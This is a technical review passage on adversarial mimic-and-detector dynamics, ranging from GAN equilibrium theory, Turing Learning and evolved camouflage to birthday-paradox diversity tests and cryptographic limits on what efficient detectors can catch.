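Grnarova and colleagues proved that this kind of training approaches a mixed equilibrium for GANs when the detector has only one layer, whatever network the generator uses. After $T$ rounds, neither player can gain more than an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ by deviating. This result is stronger than Arora and colleagues' existence proof because it includes a procedure for finding the equilibrium.

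In every round of the procedure, however, the mimic has to find its best response to all past detectors together, which is hard for a deep network. The guarantee also applies to a generator chosen at random from all those produced along the way, not to the last one. If the constant in the bound were 1, reaching an error of 0.01 would mean keeping 10,000 generators. For deep detectors, Grnarova and colleagues offer a more practical version without the guarantee.

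### Tournaments between saved players

If generators and detectors both forget what they learned earlier, training might go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, with neither improving. To check this, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, saved 20 generators and 20 detectors at different stages of a single DCGAN run on photographs of house numbers, then tested every generator against every detector.

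In each match, the detector judged 64 imitations and 64 genuine photographs, and the generator won a point for every mistake. The genuine photographs kept a detector from earning a perfect record by calling everything fake. A chess-style rating system then gave each player a single number, with more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

Later generators received higher ratings. If training had only cycled, each generator would have beaten some detectors and lost to others, and ratings would not have kept rising from one cycle to the next. The ratings also agreed with a standard measure of image quality. The run therefore made progress, at least by the standards of its own detectors.

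Players can improve overall while still cycling to a smaller degree, and a single rating per player could hide that cycling. Olsson and colleagues also added noise to the detector's input during training, which damps cycling, so a GAN trained without the noise might have done worse. Because the detectors judged one image at a time, a generator that produced only a few kinds of image could still earn a high rating.

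A larger tournament included generators that most of the detectors had never trained against, one of which was not a GAN. The final ranking broadly matched the researchers' own visual impression, but genuine photographs rated only slightly above the best imitations. In other tests, the detectors gave very low ratings to photographs with added noise, which is common in early imitations, but barely lowered their ratings for photographs almost entirely covered by black rectangles. Nothing in training teaches a detector to reject an image that resembles neither the genuine samples nor the fakes it has seen.

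Forgetting was clearest in a simple test where the target was a normal distribution with correlated dimensions. The mimic had learned to reproduce this target by update 8,000. From then on, the ordinary detectors were useless even on the crude imitations from early in training. Ordinary training does nothing to maintain a detector's ability to recognize earlier fakes once the imitations are perfect.

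Olsson and colleagues then trained a Chekhov GAN in which each player faced 10 past opponents, chosen by reservoir sampling. This method gives every earlier version the same chance of being kept, whereas a buffer with random replacement steadily loses the oldest ones. The Chekhov detectors could still judge old imitations after update 8,000, when their own mimic was nearly perfect. Ratings based on the Chekhov detectors also matched the ordinary mimic's true error more closely than ratings based on the detectors that mimic had trained with.

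## Contests between evolving populations of mimics and detectors

The old opponents in a Chekhov GAN are saved copies of a single network. In an evolving population, many different opponents coexist, and the population improves without gradients. Individuals that do well leave copies with small random changes, and those that do badly die out.

A GAN's generator resembles a population in that each random input produces a different output. In *Coevolutionary Neural Population Models*, Moran and Pollack (2018) treated each input as an individual and the output as that individual's strategy. They trained networks by gradient steps on games whose evolutionary behavior is known. One was Hawk–Dove, in which hawks fight over a resource while doves share it or retreat. The replicator equation predicts that hawks will settle at 7/12 of the population, and the network's population did. The other was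 a repeated prisoner's dilemma with occasional random mistakes, where the equation predicts that four strategies will keep rising and falling. The network's strategies rose and fell in the predicted order, although often with larger swings, when each individual had to commit almost entirely to one strategy. When individuals could mix strategies freely, the population instead converged on constant defection.

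### Turing Learning

Turing Learning sets a population of mimics against a population of detectors. Li, Gauci and Groß first proposed it in 2013, a year before the GAN, and tested it on robot swarms in *Turing learning* (2016). In the 2013 version, the detectors could probe the target's behavior as well as observe it, because they could control the stimulus it responded to.

The target in the main 2016 experiment was a simulated two-wheeled robot with one sensor that detects whether another robot is straight ahead. Four numbers define its behavior: the speed of each wheel when a robot is in view and when none is. With the right numbers, each robot reverses along a circle until another comes into view and then spins on the spot, which makes a group gather into a cluster.

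Each mimic was a set of four numbers that controlled a replica robot among ten genuine ones. Each detector was a small neural network with 46 parameters that received a robot's forward and turning speeds every tenth of a second for ten seconds, then labeled the robot genuine or fake. There were 100 mimics and 100 detectors. A mimic's fitness was the share of detectors it fooled, and a detector's was its average accuracy on genuine robots and replicas. In each generation, the fitter half of each population survived and produced mutated offspring.

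Li and colleagues ran this contest 30 times, for 1,000 generations each. Wheel speeds could range from −1 to 1. The best mimics' average error was 0.01 for both speeds used with nothing in view, and 0.07 and 0.06 for the two used with something in view. The mimics learned the first pair in about 50 generations and the second in about 200, probably because the robots had nothing in view 91% of the time. In a second task, where robots push objects together, the average errors for the six numbers ranged from 0.02 to 0.08.

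Small errors in one robot can change the behavior of a whole swarm, so Li and colleagues also built swarms entirely from replicas. For all 30 winning mimics, how tightly the replicas clustered did not differ significantly from genuine robots. In the object task, this was true of 26 of the 30.

An evolving detector can find differences that a fixed measure overlooks. A more conventional method would choose the controller parameters that minimize the squared difference between the replica's speeds and those of the genuine robots, but Li and colleagues proved that this gives the wrong controller. They also cite a 2015 experiment in which people could tell a simulated shoal of fish from a real one, even though the two matched on the measures the researchers had chosen.

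### Why the winning detectors were poor judges

The detectors did less well. Li and colleagues tested them on 14,641 possible controllers, a grid covering the full range of wheel speeds. The accuracy of each generation's fittest detector rose for about five generations, then fell, and after that fluctuated between 62% and 80%. But the accuracy of the most accurate detector in the population, found by testing all of them on the grid, rose almost steadily to more than 95%.

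Overspecialization explains this. The mimics quickly became similar, so detectors in later generations faced only a narrow range of imitations. Detectors that specialized in that range had the highest fitness, even if they could no longer recognize cruder imitations. A more general detector had no advantage, because there were no crude imitations left to catch. Gradient-trained detectors forget old imitations for a similar reason, but here the population still contained better detectors, although their fitness scores did not distinguish them.

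The researchers counted a replica as caught only if the detector labeled it fake in all ten trials. A detector that was right 90% of the time in independent trials would meet this standard only 35% of the time. The rule makes it less likely that a genuine robot will be classed as a fake, but it understates the detectors' accuracy on a single trial. Most controllers on the grid also behave quite differently from the target, so the 95% does not mean that the best detector could catch a finished mimic.

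The specialized detectors were still good enough to lead the mimics to the right controller. But Li and colleagues also suggest using the detectors to find faulty robots in a swarm, and a detector's fitness would be a poor guide to how well it would do this.

In a more recent system, the detectors' scores were also enough to produce accurate imitations. In *Generative Adversarial Neuroevolution for Control Behaviour Imitation*, Le Clei and Bellec (2023) evolved 64 mimics and 64 detectors to imitate trained agents on eight control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. Each mimic met only one detector per generation. The best mimics eventually matched the target's score on all eight tasks, in under 100 generations on some and after a few thousand on others. On two tasks, the mimics' performance sometimes fell sharply before recovering. Le Clei and Bellec suggest that the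 mimics had to try worse behavior for a while to fool improved detectors. Cycling could cause similar dips, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Cycling, disengagement and overspecialization

Overspecialization, cycling and disengagement are the three well-known failures of competitive coevolution, in which two populations evolve against each other. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) explains that each failure is more likely in a particular kind of contest.

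Cycling is more likely when strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each population keeps defeating its latest opponents but makes no lasting progress. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) relates this to the volume preservation that keeps no-regret learners circling unless something damps the motion. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes a "mediocre stable state" in which populations reuse a small set of strategies, which can look like an arms race even though neither side improves. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) notes that biologists have observed rock-paper-scissors cycles in side-blotched lizards, and that no coevolution experiment had by then shown long-term global progress.

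Disengagement is more likely when the contest favors one side. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) defines it as a loss of incentive to adapt because opponents are too weak or too strong. In Turing Learning, for example, if no mimic fooled any detector, all 100 mimics would have a fitness of zero, so selection could not favor the better ones. Similarly, a nearly perfect GAN detector provides no useful gradient.

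Overspecialization is more likely when success has several components, because an individual can then do well by mastering just one. For example, an animal that relies on color to recognize wasps could lose the ability to recognize them by their flight.

A common remedy for these failures is a "hall of fame", which keeps past champions as opponents, much like the saved players in a Chekhov GAN. Another method tried to restore the differences that selection depends on by rewarding individuals whose opponents' scores against them varied widely. According to *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, this failed because such individuals were usually not very challenging.

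### Camouflage evolved against learning predators

In camouflage, the target is the background, and the detector is a predator looking for anything that stands out. *GANmouflage* (Guo, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system, CamoGAN (Talas and colleagues, 2020), which used a GAN to camouflage simple triangular "moths" on synthetic tree bark. Guo and colleagues' own GAN colors three-dimensional objects, such as animal shapes, to hide them in photographed scenes. No single pattern matches the background from every viewpoint, so even the best mimic is imperfect. To keep the detector from overfitting, they varied the object's size and position during training. In a search test with human volunteers, their patterns hid objects significantly better than earlier methods did.

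*Coevolution of Camouflage* (Reynolds, 2023) replaces the two networks with populations of 400 prey and 40 predators. The prey are disks whose textures come from small evolving programs. In each step, the simulation places three prey on a photograph, and three predators each estimate the position of the most conspicuous one. If the most accurate estimate falls inside a disk, that prey dies and the other two produce a replacement. The least accurate predator may starve if it missed every disk and has succeeded in fewer than 40% of its last 20 hunts. The predators are neural networks that also learn during their lives from a memory of up to 500 images.

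Each side's success depends on the other's, so neither success rate measures absolute progress. Reynolds therefore measured camouflage by counting how often an unchanging "standard predator" failed to find each prey in ten trials. In two runs on photographs of redwood leaf litter, the camouflage improved quickly for about the first 5,000 of 12,000 steps, then slowly. The runs had nearly the same scores but produced visibly different patterns, so there was no single best disguise.

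Success depended heavily on the background. Almost every run produced good camouflage on backgrounds that look much the same everywhere, such as oak leaf litter. Photographs of yellow flowers on green leaves have large areas of a single color, so a pattern that blends into one area stands out in another. Reynolds estimates that only a third to a half of runs succeed on difficult backgrounds like this.

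Scores against the standard predator show that the prey improved, but the predators had no equivalent fixed test. Any pattern that always fools the standard predator gets the top score, so the scores could also miss later improvements, or prey that cycle among several good patterns. Reynolds selected most of the published images by hand, which makes them weaker evidence than the scores.

In *CamoEvo*, Hancock and Troscianko (2022) had volunteers act as predators, searching for 24 triangular prey on photographs of natural habitats. The prey that took longest to find produced the next generation. Over 15 generations, search times increased on all three backgrounds, most slowly on spring vegetation. Hancock and Troscianko do not expect evolution to find one best pattern, because predators learn to spot common patterns, which gives rare ones an advantage. A fixed detector in a GAN has the opposite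 effect, pushing mimics to crowd together. The advantage of being rare can preserve several varieties at once, but it can also make them become common one after another, like the hopping mimic on the ring of clusters.

### Targets that evolve away

In all these simulations the target stays the same, but a species that is harmed by being copied can evolve away from its mimic. *Coevolution of exploiter specialization and victim mimicry can be cyclic and saltational* (Norrström, Getz and Holmgren, 2007) simulates this with small neural networks as detectors. It cites Holmgren and Enquist (1999), who also modeled receivers as neural networks and confirmed that mimicry can arise through coevolution.

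The model could represent insects that choose plants by scent. Each plant's scent is a point in a square, and the plants are undefended, partly defended or highly defended. The undefended plants mimic the highly defended ones. Each insect has a neural network with two inputs, six hidden units and one output, which determines how strongly the insect responds to a plant.

At first, some insects specialize in the more edible plants. The undefended plants then evolve toward the scent of the highly defended ones, which evolve away, while the insects keep adapting to the difference between them. Biologists call this a Red Queen race. It ends when the defended plants reach the edge of the range of possible scents, or when mimics surround them. The mimics then catch up and match their scent completely.

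In the Dirac-GAN, the detector keeps its slope when the imitation becomes perfect. In the insect model, however, mutations gradually destroy the insects' ability to discriminate once it has no use. Within several hundred generations, the insects attack all plants alike, so they no longer single out the mimics, and the scent stops protecting the defended plants.

This resembles the equilibrium of the ideal GAN, but it does not last, because the scent being mimicked can still change. Eventually, by chance, some defended plants acquire a scent different enough that insects benefit from avoiding it. Selection then favors insects that discriminate, and the arms race begins again. In one run, the insects' responses changed abruptly at around 140,000, 154,000, 245,000 and 280,000 generations. For most of the time in between, the insects were specialists.

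Norrström and colleagues do not know how wide a range of settings produces this cycle. Their model has only about 50 plants and two scent dimensions, and a target with more dimensions would have more room to escape. Still, Casey and colleagues describe a similar cycle in their signaling game. Predators and toxic prey first establish a warning signal, harmless prey copy it, and predators may then stop heeding it if the harmless prey are valuable enough to justify the risk.

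A simple extension of the Dirac-GAN, invented for illustration, shows how the target's speed matters. Let the target move too, at position $\tau$, and let it evolve $\varepsilon$ times as fast as the mimic. Both want a low score, because a high score marks a suspected imitation. With $f(t)=t$ and a cost of vigilance $\gamma$ for the detector, the players move according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\psi, \qquad \frac{d\tau}{dt} = -\varepsilon\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = (\theta-\tau) - \gamma\psi.$$

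The gap between mimic and target shrinks to zero if the target is slower than the mimic, eventually grows without limit if the target is faster, and never changes if their speeds are equal. In the equal-speed case, with a gap of 1 and $\gamma=0.5$, the detector's slope rises to 2, and the mimic and target then keep moving in the same direction at a speed of 2. An observer who measured only the mimic would see rapid evolution, even though the mimic would never get closer to its target.

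The cuckoo finch eggs that Dixit and colleagues studied resemble the case of equal speeds, although the mimic may have gained slightly. Their similarity to host eggs increased by an estimated 4% (95% confidence interval −3% to 12%).

According to Week and Nuismer's (2021) summary, theory predicts that contests between species lead either to cyclic chases or to escalation that continues until some other kind of selection stops it. *Coevolutionary chase in two-species systems with applications to mimicry* (1998) derives conditions for cyclic chases in a simple genetic model where both species can evolve.

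### When disguise and vigilance are both costly

Costs can also stop a race before the imitation is perfect. Another invented extension of the Dirac-GAN, again with a fixed target at 0, gives the mimic a natural form at $a$ and makes it pay $\frac{c}{2}(\theta-a)^2$ for disguising itself. The detector pays $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ for vigilance, which has the same form as a gradient penalty. The equations become

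$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\psi - c(\theta-a), \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = \theta - \gamma\psi.$$

At rest, the second equation gives $\psi=\theta/\gamma$. Putting this into the first gives

$$\theta^* = \frac{\gamma c a}{1+\gamma c}.$$

If at least one cost is positive, the eigenvalues are either complex with a negative real part, $-(c+\gamma)/2$, or real and negative, so the players settle. The table shows where they settle when the mimic's natural form is at 1.

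| Disguise cost $c$ | Vigilance cost $\gamma$ | Mimic's position | Detector's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never settles | Never settles |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Imperfect imitation is stable only when disguise and vigilance both carry a penalty. If disguise has no penalty, the mimic keeps improving as long as the detector has any slope. If vigilance has no penalty, the detector keeps getting steeper until the mimic reaches the target, and then it has to stay steep to keep the mimic there. With both penalties at 0.5, each player stops when the penalty for a further change would exceed the gain. The mimic then stays at 0.2, where a detector could still tell it from the target.

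The detector can benefit from a penalty on its vigilance. At equilibrium, its payoff is $\psi\theta - \frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$. With $c=0.5$, this is zero when $\gamma=0$ and 0.04 when $\gamma=0.5$. The penalty makes the detector less vigilant, which puts less pressure on the mimic and leaves a difference that the detector can use.

Lehtonen and Whitehead (2014) modeled costs more realistically in *Sexual deception*. Some orchids attract male insects by imitating the scent of females. In the model, female and mimic signals are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but their averages may differ. A male accepts any signal within a chosen distance of the female average.

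If the averages are two units apart, a male who accepts signals up to two units away responds to 95% of females and 50% of mimics. Reducing his limit to one unit lowers these figures to 68% and 16%. He then rejects most of the mimics he would have accepted, but also more than a quarter of the females. Against a perfect mimic, he would lose the same share of females without getting better at telling them from mimics. When mimicry has little downside for the mimic, the model therefore usually ends with accurate mimics and undemanding males, even if being fooled is very harmful to males.

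When the penalties for mimicry and for being fooled are both high, however, mimicry disappears. At intermediate penalties, it survives only if the mimic starts out close enough to the target. With a limit of one unit, a male accepts a mimic four units away only about 0.1% of the time, and moving half a unit closer raises this to only 0.6%, so even a small penalty can outweigh the benefit. The Dirac-GAN has no such threshold because the detector's slope is the same everywhere, so a distant mimic gains as much from each step as a close one.

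The receiver's cost also differs between the two models. A high cost of being fooled gives males a reason to be stricter, while $\gamma$ is a cost of being strict. A bird that risks a sting whenever it mistakes a wasp for a hoverfly faces the second kind of cost. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested the effect of this kind of cost on human volunteers, who had to distinguish artificial mimics from their targets. Volunteers who "attacked" a target by mistake received either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration. The results agreed with the hypothesis that more harmful mistakes make predators more cautious and so weaken selection against imperfect mimics, much as a higher $\gamma$ leaves the mimic farther from its target.

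## Mimics that fool every detector of limited power

A detector may accept imperfect imitations because scrutiny takes time and effort, but it may also lack the capacity to tell them from the real thing. If a mimic fools every network of a given size, more training won't help a detector of that size catch it.

### The limited-diversity theorem

Arora and colleagues, who proved that a finite mixture of generators can reach an approximate equilibrium, also showed that a successful mimic can be very repetitive. It needs only a fixed list of outputs, from which it picks one at random each time. Suppose the detector has $p$ parameters, and let $\varepsilon$ be the most it may gain over random guessing. A list of length

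$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2\log(LL_\phi\,p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is then enough. Here $c$ is a constant, $\Delta$ limits the size of the payoff, $L$ limits how fast the detector's output changes with its parameters, and $L_\phi$ limits how fast the payoff changes with that output. Apart from constants and logarithms, the length is $p/\varepsilon^2$. Doubling the detector's size roughly doubles the list, and halving $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples it. As with the mixture of generators, the variety of the target makes no difference.

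An unrestricted detector could beat this mimic by memorizing the list. A new photograph would almost never match a listed image pixel for pixel, so a detector that rejected exactly the listed images would hardly ever be wrong. The theorem holds because a detector with $p$ parameters is too small to memorize the list.

To prove it, Arora and colleagues fill the list with random samples from the target. For any one detector, the average score on the list is probably close to its average on the whole target, just as a poll of randomly chosen voters is probably close to the election result. The chance of a large discrepancy falls exponentially as the list grows. But the detector trains after the list is fixed, so it could be one for which the list is unrepresentative. The list therefore has to be representative for every possible detector at once.

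Arora and colleagues cover the infinitely many parameter settings with a finite grid, fine enough that every detector is close to some grid point and scores nearly the same as the detector at that point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $p$ times a logarithmic factor, while the chance of failure at each point shrinks exponentially with $\varepsilon^2 m$. Once $m$ exceeds the length in the formula, the chances of failure across the grid add up to less than one, so some list must work at every grid point and therefore for every detector.

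As a simplified example, suppose the detector gives each sample a score between 0 and 1 and has a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits. There are at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ such detectors. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, a list of about 1.1 billion imitations can keep the gap between the average scores for genuine samples and imitations below 0.1 for every such detector. None can then exceed 55% accuracy on a single sample. A billion images is a tiny fraction of all possible photographs, and a shorter list might also work.

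Giving the detector more genuine samples does not help, because it has too few parameters, not too little data. A search for copied training images would not expose the mimic either, since the mimic's list can consist entirely of new images. Arora and colleagues add that if the human visual cortex is comparable to a network of moderate size, a GAN could satisfy human viewers in the same way without having learned its target.

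The theorem proves that repetitive mimics can succeed, but it doesn't show that training produces them. Choosing detectors to suit the mimic partly addresses this problem. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, a 2018 paper, describes detectors designed for particular families of generators. If the family includes the target, detectors of limited power can approximate the Wasserstein distance between the target and any mimic in the family. A mimic in the family that fools them must be close to the target, and so must be diverse. This is consistent with the theorem, because a generator that picks from a fixed list need not belong to the family.

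### Estimating a repertoire from duplicates

To find out whether real GANs had small repertoires, Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, counted duplicates. Their method uses the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two share a birthday about half the time, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Likewise, if a generator has $N$ equally likely outputs, a batch of $s$ contains a duplicate with probability of about

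$$1 - e^{-s^2/2N}.$$

If half of all batches contain a duplicate, $N$ is about $0.72s^2$. Arora and Zhang used the simpler estimate $s^2$.

A GAN's random input is continuous, so its images should not repeat exactly, and the researchers looked for near-duplicates instead. A computer picked out the 20 most similar pairs of images in each batch, and the researchers judged by eye whether a person would consider the two images in each pair the same.

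The first tests used GANs trained on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of about 11,000 celebrities. For a DCGAN, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. Squaring the batch size gives an estimated repertoire of 160,000 faces, and the birthday-problem formula gives about 115,000. With batches of 640, the chance of a duplicate rose to 90%, which implies a repertoire of about 89,000 by the same formula. A mixture of three DCGANs did no better than one.

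Another design, Adversarially Learned Inference (ALI), needed batches of 1,000, which put its estimated repertoire at up to a million. ALI also trains a network that converts images back into the generator's random inputs. The extra network seemed to help, but Arora, Risteski and Zhang proved in *Do GANs learn the distribution?* (2018) that such training cannot rule out severe mode collapse either.

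The results varied more on CIFAR-10. Arora and Zhang tested each of its ten classes separately, using a Stacked GAN, which at the time had the highest inception score of any generator on that dataset.

| Class | Batch size at which duplicates become likely | Estimated repertoire ($s^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, frogs | 50 | 2,500 |
| Cats, trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Horses | 200 | 40,000 |
| Dogs | 300 | 90,000 |
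| Airplanes, birds, deer, ships | 500 | 250,000 |

CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images per class, and the estimates for cars and frogs are below that number. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, which suggests that the generator lacked variety but had not memorized its data.

The test can mislead when some outputs are much more common than others. If a generator produces one image 10% of the time and never repeats any other, a batch of 20 contains a duplicate about 61% of the time, even though the generator can produce an enormous number of different images. Arora and Zhang also count this unevenness as a failure, and they found it in the car images. The test also requires clear pictures. For bedrooms, the closest matches were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, and these corrupted images made up 43 of 900 samples.

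They also trained DCGANs with detectors of eight different sizes. The estimated repertoire grew roughly in proportion to the detector's size, much as $p/\varepsilon^2$ would suggest, before leveling off. They call this a crude first test, and the theorem gives only a sufficient repertoire size, so the agreement is suggestive at best.

### Diversity in later generators

Two later studies applied the birthday test to other GANs. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) found duplicates in batches of 250 faces, which implies a repertoire of about 60,000 faces, three times the size of its training set. *Estimating the Support Size of GANs for High Energy Physics* tested a GAN that imitates simulated readings from a particle detector. It estimated a repertoire of about 400 readings for the GAN and more than 4,000 for the simulation. The estimates depended heavily on how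 similar two readings had to be to count as duplicates, which the paper describes as the method's main weakness.

Diffusion models train without an opponent, so the limited-diversity theorem does not apply to them, but they too can miss part of their target. *Spatial Functa* (2023) describes a diffusion model that had memorized images from CIFAR-10. If it had memorized all 5,000 training images in a class and produced them equally often, 5,000 samples would have included about

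$$5000\left(1-\left(\tfrac{4999}{5000}\right)^{5000}\right) \approx 3161$$

different images. The model produced significantly fewer, so it had either memorized only some of the images or strongly favored them.

Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a general measure in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (2024). They match each generated image to the most similar training image, count how many different training images come up, and estimate how many would come up if sampling continued forever. The software that compares images underestimates variety even in real photographs, so they divide the estimate by the score for real data. None of the leading models they tested exceeded 77% of the training data's diversity.

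This result is not directly comparable with the birthday test, because it measures how much of the training set a generator covers rather than how many different images it can produce. A generator could match every training image and still produce few others. The result does show that incomplete coverage persisted in GANs developed after 2017.

### Imitations that no efficient detector can catch

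A large enough detector catches any mimic that draws from a fixed list. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes mimics that would fool even detectors much larger than themselves, if certain pseudorandom generators exist.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short string of random bits, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell from a truly random one. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that an equivalent condition is that no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit from the earlier ones.

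Chen and colleagues assume that some pseudorandom generators are also "local", meaning that each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed. The output must be longer than the seed by a polynomial factor. The leading candidate is Goldreich's generator, which chooses a few seed positions at random for each output bit and applies the same simple rule to the bits in those positions.

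In the experiment, the mimic expands a 50-bit seed into 200 bits, and the target is 200 truly random bits. The mimic has at most $2^{50}$ outputs, about $10^{15}$, while the target has $2^{200}$, about $10^{60}$. The mimic can therefore produce almost none of the target's strings, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is almost 1. A detector with unlimited time could try every seed and reject any string that one of them produced. Each extra seed bit doubles the work, so this search soon becomes impossible with longer seeds.

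"Far" in the theorem refers to the Wasserstein distance, which must stay above a fixed amount as the networks grow. In the bit-string case, turning the mimic's distribution into the target's requires changing at least one bit in almost every string. The imitations can be far from the target in this sense without looking any less random.

The proof first builds the local generator as a small neural network, which is possible because each output bit depends on so few inputs. If a detector network of polynomial size could tell the generator's output from random bits, an ordinary computer program could run that detector and break the pseudorandom generator, contradicting the assumption that it is secure. Chen and colleagues then group the output bits into numbers between 0 and 1 and pass them through a network that turns uniform noise into the desired target. Finally, they replace the random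 seed bits with Gaussian noise, which a steep function pushes close to −1 or 1.

The result covers any target that a suitable shallow network can produce and that no distribution on at most $2^m$ points closely approximates, where $m$ is the number of random inputs to the mimic. The mimic is also shallow and of polynomial size, while the detectors can be deeper and larger, as long as their size, depth, steepness and numerical precision grow only polynomially. Even with unlimited genuine data, their advantage in telling the mimic from the target is smaller than one over any polynomial. The mimic's failure to match the target cannot be attributed to its small size, because another network of similar depth produces the target exactly.

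### How secure is the assumption?

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that they exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Chen and colleagues need the stronger assumption that local pseudorandom generators exist, because a neural network that imitated an arbitrary one could be exponentially steep, which would make the mimic more powerful than the detectors it fooled.

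Several broad families of algorithms provably fail to break Goldreich's generator, and researchers still assume it is secure, for example in *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025). Proving its security without assumptions would be very hard. Chen and colleagues show that even a proof against shallow detectors barely larger than their input would settle a major open problem about the power of simple circuits.

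Their own experiment adds only a little support. They trained four detectors, with one to four hidden layers, on the 200-bit strings, and none did better than guessing on new samples. A better detector could still exist, because all four networks were small and trained in the same way.

They also think ordinary GAN training is unlikely to find such a mimic. Training may favor simpler solutions. Positive results already exist for restricted generators, although Chen and colleagues note that these often need strong assumptions or weaken quickly as the dimension of the data grows.

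Another response is to accept such a mimic as good enough, because output that no efficient algorithm can tell from the target should serve any practical purpose equally well. *Generative Models of Huge Objects* (2023) applies this standard to generators, and *Defensive Generation* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for building models that a chosen collection of tests cannot refute. The standard also suits mimicry in nature, where a resemblance only has to fool the receiver.

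### Targets that no efficient mimic can copy

Cryptography can also help the detector. In *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, Risteski and Vuong (2026) constructed targets for which an efficient detector catches every efficient learner. An Ising model assigns probabilities to patterns of switches, each up or down, according to how pairs of switches interact. Risteski and Vuong encoded a digital signature scheme in these interactions, so that a typical genuine sample contains a message with a valid signature.

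Anyone can check such a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can sign a new message. A mimic without the key must either repeat signed messages from its training data or produce invalid signatures. The detector checks the signature and compares the message with the training data to recognize repeats. The result holds even if the mimic is given polynomially many genuine samples and every interaction in the model. It depends on the computational Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in cryptography.

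They contrast this with a target from 1994 in which the first half of each string is random and a pseudorandom function computes the second half from the first. If neither side has access to the function, a mimic that outputs random noise fools every efficient detector. A detector with access to the function could catch the noise immediately by checking the second half.

Limited computing power can therefore help either side. It helps mimics when genuine samples have no feature that a detector can check efficiently, and it helps detectors when checking is easy but forging is hard. Neither theorem shows which case applies to photographs or wasps.

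### What repeated observation adds

The total variation distance (TV) limits even a detector with unlimited computing power to an accuracy of $\frac{1}{2}(1+\mathrm{TV})$ on a single sample. With $n$ independent samples from one source, the ceiling rises to

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})^n.$$

The narrow mimic of Lin and colleagues, which never produced a number below 0.2, reaches this ceiling exactly. The formula comes from generating genuine and fake samples in pairs so that the two samples in each pair match as often as possible. They match with probability $1-\mathrm{TV}$, so all $n$ pairs match with probability $(1-\mathrm{TV})^n$, and when they do, the detector can only guess.

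The total variation distance (TV) between the fair coin and the coin that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.4. The best detector counts heads and labels the coin biased if there are enough.

| Tosses | Heads needed to call the coin biased | Best accuracy | Ceiling from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 80% | 89% |
| 5 | 4 | 87% | 96% |
| 10 | 8 | 94% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 15 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

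The detector classifies a coin as biased if it lands heads at least eight times in ten tosses. This rule correctly identifies 93.0% of biased coins and 94.5% of fair ones, or about 94% overall.

Better mimics take longer to catch. If the biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, 95% accuracy takes about 270 tosses. At 51%, it takes about 27,000. Cutting the bias to a tenth multiplies the necessary tosses by a hundred, but enough tosses will reveal any fixed bias. In one step of their proof, Risteski and Vuong could have used samples that were off by a small constant amount, but the error would have become obvious over many samples, so they added a correction.

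Duplicates expose the fixed-list mimic in a similar way. It has 1.1 billion equally likely outputs, enough that no million-parameter detector can exceed 55% accuracy on a single image. But a batch of about 39,000 images has an even chance of containing an exact repeat, which genuine photographs would almost never produce. A detector needs enough memory to compare all the images to find the repeat, so the theorem, which covers only limited detectors, no longer applies to it.

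### When more looks do not help

These gains require independent samples. Ten photographs of the same coin toss contain no more information than one, so the best accuracy stays at 70%. If each toss appears twice, ten observations contain only as much information as five, and the best accuracy is 87% rather than 94%. A bird that keeps looking at the same hoverfly may notice a new detail from another angle, but it does not get a new independent sample of the species with each look.

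A detector that wrongly assumes independence also becomes overconfident. A single head is 1.8 times as likely from the biased coin as from the fair one. If the detector counts ten views of that head as ten separate heads, it calculates odds of $1.8^{10}$, or about 357 to 1, that the coin is biased. It would make this mistake with half of all fair coins.

Even independent samples may not reveal a difference that is computationally hidden. For the pseudorandom mimic, the total variation distance is already almost 1 on a single string, so the detector has enough evidence but lacks the computing power to use it. Suppose a detector could tell $n$ imitations from $n$ genuine strings with advantage $\delta$, the difference between its acceptance rates for the two groups. If the genuine strings are replaced with imitations one at a time, at least one replacement must change the acceptance rate by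 $\delta/n$ or more. A detector for single strings could generate the other strings in the group itself and so achieve an advantage of at least $\delta/n$.

The advantage on $n$ strings is therefore at most $n$ times the best advantage an efficient detector can have on one. If the best advantage on one string is $2^{-40}$, a million strings give an advantage of less than one in a million. With the coins, by contrast, the advantage on a single toss is large enough to accumulate quickly.

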